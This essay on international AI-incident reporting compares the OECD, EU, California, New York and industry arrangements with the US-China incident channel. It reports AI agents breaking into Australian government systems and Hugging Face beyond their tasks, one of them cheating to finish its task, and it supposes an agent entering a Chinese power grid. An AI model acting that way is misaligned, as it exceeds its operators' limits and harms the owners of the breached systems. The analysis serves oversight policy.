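Confidential reporting has a good record in aviation. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly. But a government whose systems have been broken into wants to know who did it, so a scheme that hides the reporter's name suits near misses better than cases like Australia's.

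Reciprocity works only between parties that have something to trade. American developers can swap incident reports with each other, but Barbados has no AI laboratory and nothing to offer in return, so it depends on a legal duty or goodwill to receive them.

### What the rules require

In February 2025 the OECD published a common reporting framework for AI incidents, with 29 items of information, seven of them compulsory for anyone who uses it. It helps regulators understand the terms in reports from other countries, but no government or company has to use it. The OECD also compiles a public monitor of AI incidents from news coverage, so the monitor could not have included the Australian break-in before September.

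The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the European Commission without undue delay, and to national authorities where appropriate. The code of practice that accompanies the Act gives companies two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm, counted from when they learn that their model was involved.

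California's law, SB 53, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get round controls counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. State officials did not treat the Hugging Face incident as reportable, probably because nobody was hurt. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give developers with annual revenue above 500 million dollars only 72 hours to report.

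Companies also share information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined a year later. In March 2025 the forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The members are competitors who face the same attackers. Only they benefit from the arrangement, which depends on each of them sharing in return. No government is a party to the agreement.

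| Arrangement | Duty to report | Deadline after discovery | Who receives the report | Route to another government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD framework | None | None | Whoever adopts the form | Only if governments choose to exchange forms |
| EU AI Act and code | Legal, for the most capable models on the EU market | 2 to 15 days | European Commission | EU members, where appropriate |
| California | Legal | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | State emergency office | The office may pass it to Washington |
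| New York, from 2027 | Legal | 72 hours | State officials | None required |
| Frontier Model Forum | By agreement among members | None made public | Other members | None |

Only the European rules provide a regular route for incident reports from a company in one country to the authorities of several others, and that route stops at the EU's borders. None of these arrangements would have helped Australia, though the compulsory reporting it announced in November should fill that gap at home. If many countries wrote their own rules, a developer could face dozens of different forms and deadlines, a problem the OECD's framework could solve.

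Shorter deadlines would also have helped less than they appear to, because 54 of the 84 days between the Australian break-in and OpenAI's email passed before the company knew about the break-in. California's deadline would have cut the total to 69 days and New York's to 57. Cutting it much further would require developers to watch their agents more closely, as OpenAI has promised to do.

Penalties differ even more than deadlines. California can fine a developer up to 1 million dollars for a violation, while the EU can fine one up to 3 per cent of turnover, which would be 600 million for a company with turnover of 20 billion.

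### What counts as a control incident

The United States added voluntary guidance on 16 October 2026. It essentially defines a control incident as one in which an AI system takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break its operator's limits. Unlike California's definition of loss of control, this one does not require anyone to be hurt, so it covers both of OpenAI's break-ins. But because the guidance is voluntary, it gives foreign governments no right to be told about either.

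The phrase "nobody instructed" will cause arguments. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, denied that the agent at Hugging Face had run amok, on the grounds that it had a task and cheated to complete it. A developer could use the same reasoning to classify an embarrassing case as ordinary bad behaviour in a test. The second half of the definition partly prevents this, because the operator's limits are usually on record and a regulator can check whether the agent broke them.

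The definition leaves out deliberate attacks. On 4 December the *New York Times* reported that American officials suspected hackers tied to China of using an AI tool called Artex to break into several US agencies, including networks used by the CIA and the FBI. China denied it, according to The Straits Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*. If people directed the tool, this was espionage and not a control incident, but the victim of a break-in may at first be unable to tell which it is.

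### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The main argument for the line that the United States and China agreed to set up in September 2026 is that one country could mistake an accident for an attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who pointed out that if an escaped agent entered sensitive American or Chinese systems, it was unclear how either government could assure the other that it was not attacking.

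The United States and China held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but the delegations were mismatched, with technical experts on the American side and political and foreign policy officials on the Chinese side, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that this channel did not survive the change of administration in Washington. In May 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to restart talks, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Officials held the first round that September, during trade talks, Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported.

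After the Washington summit, each government published its own text. The White House fact sheet, which Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reprints, announced "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" and a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026". China's State Council used almost the same words but wrote "AI", and put the next exchange "in November", as *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows by quoting both. The governments described their agreement on vocabulary differently. In the American text, the two leaders agreed to say "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry would say only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*

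China and the United States also described the dialogue's purpose differently. China's foreign ministry called it an important pathway for global AI governance and repeated that the United Nations should have the central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent named more specific subjects, including uncontrollable agents and the spread of cyberattack and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. For now, an American official who wants a quiet line for emergencies and a Chinese official who wants a step towards UN rules can both support this channel.

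Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should be involved in any military decision that uses AI, and that AI should not launch major military operations by itself (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No written statement included this agreement (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). Xinhua gave a broader account, reporting that Xi had urged the two countries to prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control (Rediff, 2026). Neither side announced that the incident channel had opened.

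US and Chinese officials were due to hold their next round of talks on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("The China-US AI dialogue takes the stage") in Taiwan's United Daily News. Neither government appears to have published a result by early December. On 5 December, Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, called for a hotline between the West and China for serious AI incidents. Hà Nội Mới's report on the speech, *MI6 đề xuất lập đường dây nóng về AI với Trung Quốc*, added that neither Washington nor Beijing had announced whether their own channel was working.

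About ten weeks had passed since the summit, about as long as the original hotline between Washington and Moscow took in 1963 from the signing of the agreement on 20 June to its first day of operation on 30 August. The two superpowers had settled the equipment and cable routes before they signed, whereas in 2026 the leaders announced the channel and left the details to later meetings. The delay is therefore not a sign that the plan has failed, and the two governments could have opened the line without announcing it.

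### Who answers, and what they can say

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would tell the other. Investor Stephen Wu, in written comments published in the Straits Times preview of the talks, asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and "who sits at each end".

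Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who also run the trade talks, have so far handled the dialogue. This gives it senior attention but ties it to a trade truce that the two sides extended by only two months in September. Economic officials may not be the right people to answer an emergency call about an uncontrolled AI agent in a power grid, and neither government has named anyone else yet.

A crisis line is useless if one side doesn't answer. China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. At the September summit the two sides also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but neither text explains how those would connect with the AI channel. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy argue in *Before the first AI crisis*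 (2026) that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis. Regular calls about small incidents would build that habit and show each side who answers.

The person who answers also has to be believed. Suppose an AI agent from an American laboratory has broken into a Chinese power company's computers, and Beijing thinks an accident and an attack equally likely. If Washington would claim it was an accident in either case, Beijing would learn nothing from the claim. Suppose instead that Washington would hand over the agent's activity records in eight out of ten accidents but only two out of ten attacks, because the records of an attack would show the orders behind it. Receiving the records would then raise Beijing's estimate of the likelihood of an accident from 50 to 80 per cent, but Beijing could also learn from them how an American model breaks into power companies.

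A government also cannot warn others about an incident it does not know about. In the July case, OpenAI took eight days to notice what its agents had done. If they had entered the Chinese power company on 11 July, an American warning could have come no earlier than 19 July, and only if OpenAI had chosen to tell Washington at once. California's law would not have required OpenAI to report the incident if nobody was hurt. Beijing may be better informed about its own networks. Under Chinese rules in force since November 2025, most network operators must report a serious cybersecurity incident within four hours. But these rules, too, mainly bind the operator whose network is affected, and they may not apply to a developer whose agent has broken into someone else's network.

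### What two rivals have supplied

The United States and China agreed on a channel without a leading state to organise it, and neither had to pay or threaten the other. This is weak evidence against the view that only a leading state can supply such arrangements, because a telephone line costs almost nothing and by early December there was no public evidence that anyone had used it. The channel passes the existence and participation tests, but nothing yet shows that it passes the conduct test. The nuclear notification convention of 1986 came into force a month after states adopted it, but it could rely on an agency that already existed.

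Snidal's small-group argument applies better to a hotline than to the reports it is meant to carry. A hotline needs only two states, and both gain from it. A state that tells the other a break-in was an accident also benefits at once, since the message may prevent retaliation. A warning that a model nearly escaped, with an explanation of how, mostly helps the receiver. The hotline will therefore probably carry the first kind of message and very little of the second, however well it works.

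Companies' record on reporting incidents is more mixed than the theory about kinds of goods predicted. Under that theory, holders of incident information would report mostly what others would have discovered anyway, which is roughly what happened with Hugging Face. The Australian case is evidence against the theory, because OpenAI reported a serious break-in that the victim had missed. OpenAI reported it a month late, after the Hugging Face incident had already drawn attention to its agents, but had no clear legal duty to report it.

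Rivalry seems to have affected which countries are included in incident-reporting channels more than whether those channels exist. The two powers built their channel outside both NAAIMES and WAICO, and it excludes third countries. The governments that signed in Paris recognised the value of early warning but did not set up a channel of their own. Metreweli's proposal would add a Western channel to the bilateral one, but even then a country like Australia could still have been left to learn of an incident by email.

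The United States could close much of this gap alone. Most frontier developers are American, and a federal law could require them to notify any foreign government whose systems their agents had entered, within days of finding out. Such a law would place little burden on Washington and would have helped Australia far more than a hotline to Beijing. The situation resembles the one Kindleberger described, in which the state best able to supply a public good had not chosen to.
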